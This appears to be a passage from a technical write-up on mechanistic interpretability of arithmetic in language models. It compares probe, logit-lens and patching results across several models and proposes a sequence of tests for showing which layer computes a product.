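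A probe can predict digits of a product before the model has computed it. A forum post about how Qwen multiplies describes probes trained at each layer to predict the digits of the answer. At layer 20, the probe's first guess was right 50.8% of the time, and the right digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. The probe at layer 5 did about as well, though Batson, replying to the post, thought it very unlikely that the model had calculated anything by then. Once attention has moved some information about the operands, a probe can learn to do rough arithmetic with it. For instance, knowing that both operands are large narrows down the first digit of the product.

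A more powerful reader makes this problem worse. The post's author used two language models, one trained to describe Qwen's layer 20 activations in words and the other to turn those descriptions back into activations. The descriptions for 7 × 24 = 168 mentioned other problems, such as 9 × 12 = 108 for the first digit. The relevant digit of the result in the description matched the digit Qwen went on to write in 90.5% of cases, against 15% for shuffled pairs. But when the author changed that digit in the description and put the rebuilt activations into Qwen, it switched to the new digit only about 5% of the time. The describing model can do simple arithmetic itself, so it may have finished a calculation that Qwen hadn't.

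Information can also be readable from a model's layers without determining its answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) on three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong. In the deep layers, probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on at least roughly 80% of the problems the model got wrong.

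Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, other probes could read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probes could add, they should have found the sum at layer 5. This control is sensible, but it doesn't rule out some help from the probes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum. A probe that looked for the digit around a circle did well, while one that looked along a straight line failed at every layer.

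The choice of problems used to train a probe can also shift the layer at which a result seems to appear. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers). Probes for carries and for the whole sum were close to 100% accurate by layer 19, but probes for the separate digits of the sum became reliable only after about layer 28. Yan interprets this to mean that the model calculates first and represents the digits later. However, each whole-sum probe had to choose within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where only the last digit varies, so it was in effect reading the last digit at layer 19. The digit probes may therefore have become reliable later because they covered a wider range of problems, not because they detected a later stage of the calculation.

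Yan found that a probe trained to read the hundreds digit of sums also worked on products, with a peak accuracy above 80%. The model seems to represent the answers to both operations in a similar way, at least by the time the probe can read them. This doesn't show that the model computes them in the same place, and Yan didn't test whether changing what the probes read would change the answer.

The logit lens tends to detect an answer late, because it can detect it only once it is in the form that the output step uses. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied it to additions and subtractions in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers (counted from 1). For sums up to 520, the right answer started to appear around layers 35 to 40, and for sums below 100 it appeared as early as layer 26. They suggest that the model may use different mechanisms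 for easy and hard sums. But the same delay would occur without any change of mechanism if the right answer had a smaller lead over other candidates on harder sums.

In the same study, the model used the operator many layers before the logit lens showed it. The plus sign became reliably readable in the attention outputs only at layer 37. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output of layer 14 at the last position with one from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%. Feucht and colleagues found a similar delay. They could change the model's answer to a calendar question by patching after layer 18, but a probe for the circular pattern that represents months and weekdays didn't detect the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

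The dates for Llama 3 and 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers, show how much depends on the method:

| Finding | Layers | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last token collects the operands | 15 and 16 | Restricting attention | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| A probe can read the answer | From 16 | Probe | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Copying the sum changes the answer | After the MLP step of 18 | Patching part of the stream | Feucht and colleagues |
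| A probe identifies the sum almost perfectly | From 19 | Probe | Yan |
| The answer is among the top three tokens | About 24 | Logit lens | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| The right sum first ranks top | 23 to 31, most often 30 | Logit lens | Yan |

For addition, the patching results place the calculation at least five layers before the last quarter of the model, where the logit lens alone would place it. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' comparison, the model could do without the late MLP steps that had the strongest logit-lens signals.

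### From "needed" to "computed here"

A layer sweep produces a list of layers that might compute the product. The tests below use one of these layers and the example 7 × 24, and each test rules out an explanation that the previous ones leave open.

1. Confirm that the model needs the layer for multiplication, using mean ablation, new problems and the control tasks. Ablating the attention and MLP steps separately, and the operand positions and the equals sign separately, shows what to examine next. Because of self-repair, a layer that fails this test may still contribute.

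2. Find where delivery ends by copying the whole stream at the equals sign, one layer at a time, from a problem with a different product. If the copied answer doesn't take over until well after the candidate layer, operands are still arriving, and the layer may only help to deliver them. Success in the last few layers means little, because there is hardly anything left that could overwrite the copy.

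3. Separate operands from results by copying only the candidate layer's output, first from 8 × 21 and then from 9 × 13. If the layer carries operands, both copies should disturb the answer. If it carries the product, only the copy from 9 × 13 should.

4. Copy one operand and the product separately, before and after the layer. If the layer forms the product, the operand copy should give 216 before the layer and stop working after it, while the product copy should give 117 only after it. The procedure that finds the relevant parts of the stream should learn from some operand pairs and be tested on others, since a flexible search could otherwise succeed by memorising answers.

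5. Show that the layer's own output is responsible. Zeroing the neurons that appear to form the product should stop the product from appearing, even though the operands are still available. Keeping only those neurons in the layer should preserve most of the accuracy. The errors should also fit the proposed function, as they did when Feucht and colleagues zeroed the neurons for odd and even sums.

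6. Repeat the tests on longer products. For 47 × 86, "the product" is too coarse a target, because the model may compute each column separately. The researcher should copy one column total or carry at a time from a problem that matches in everything else. Bai and colleagues gave a fuller account of this kind for their small transformer, but only after working out where it stored each pair of digits.

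Passing only the first test supports only the claim that the model needs the layer. Passing the third supports the claim that the layer carries information about the product, but the claim that the product is computed there requires passing the fourth and fifth. The tests may also show that copies of the product become effective gradually over many layers, as Nikankin and colleagues' partial rules would predict. The accurate answer is then a range of layers, and the layer with the largest drop in the sweep is only the one the model needs most.
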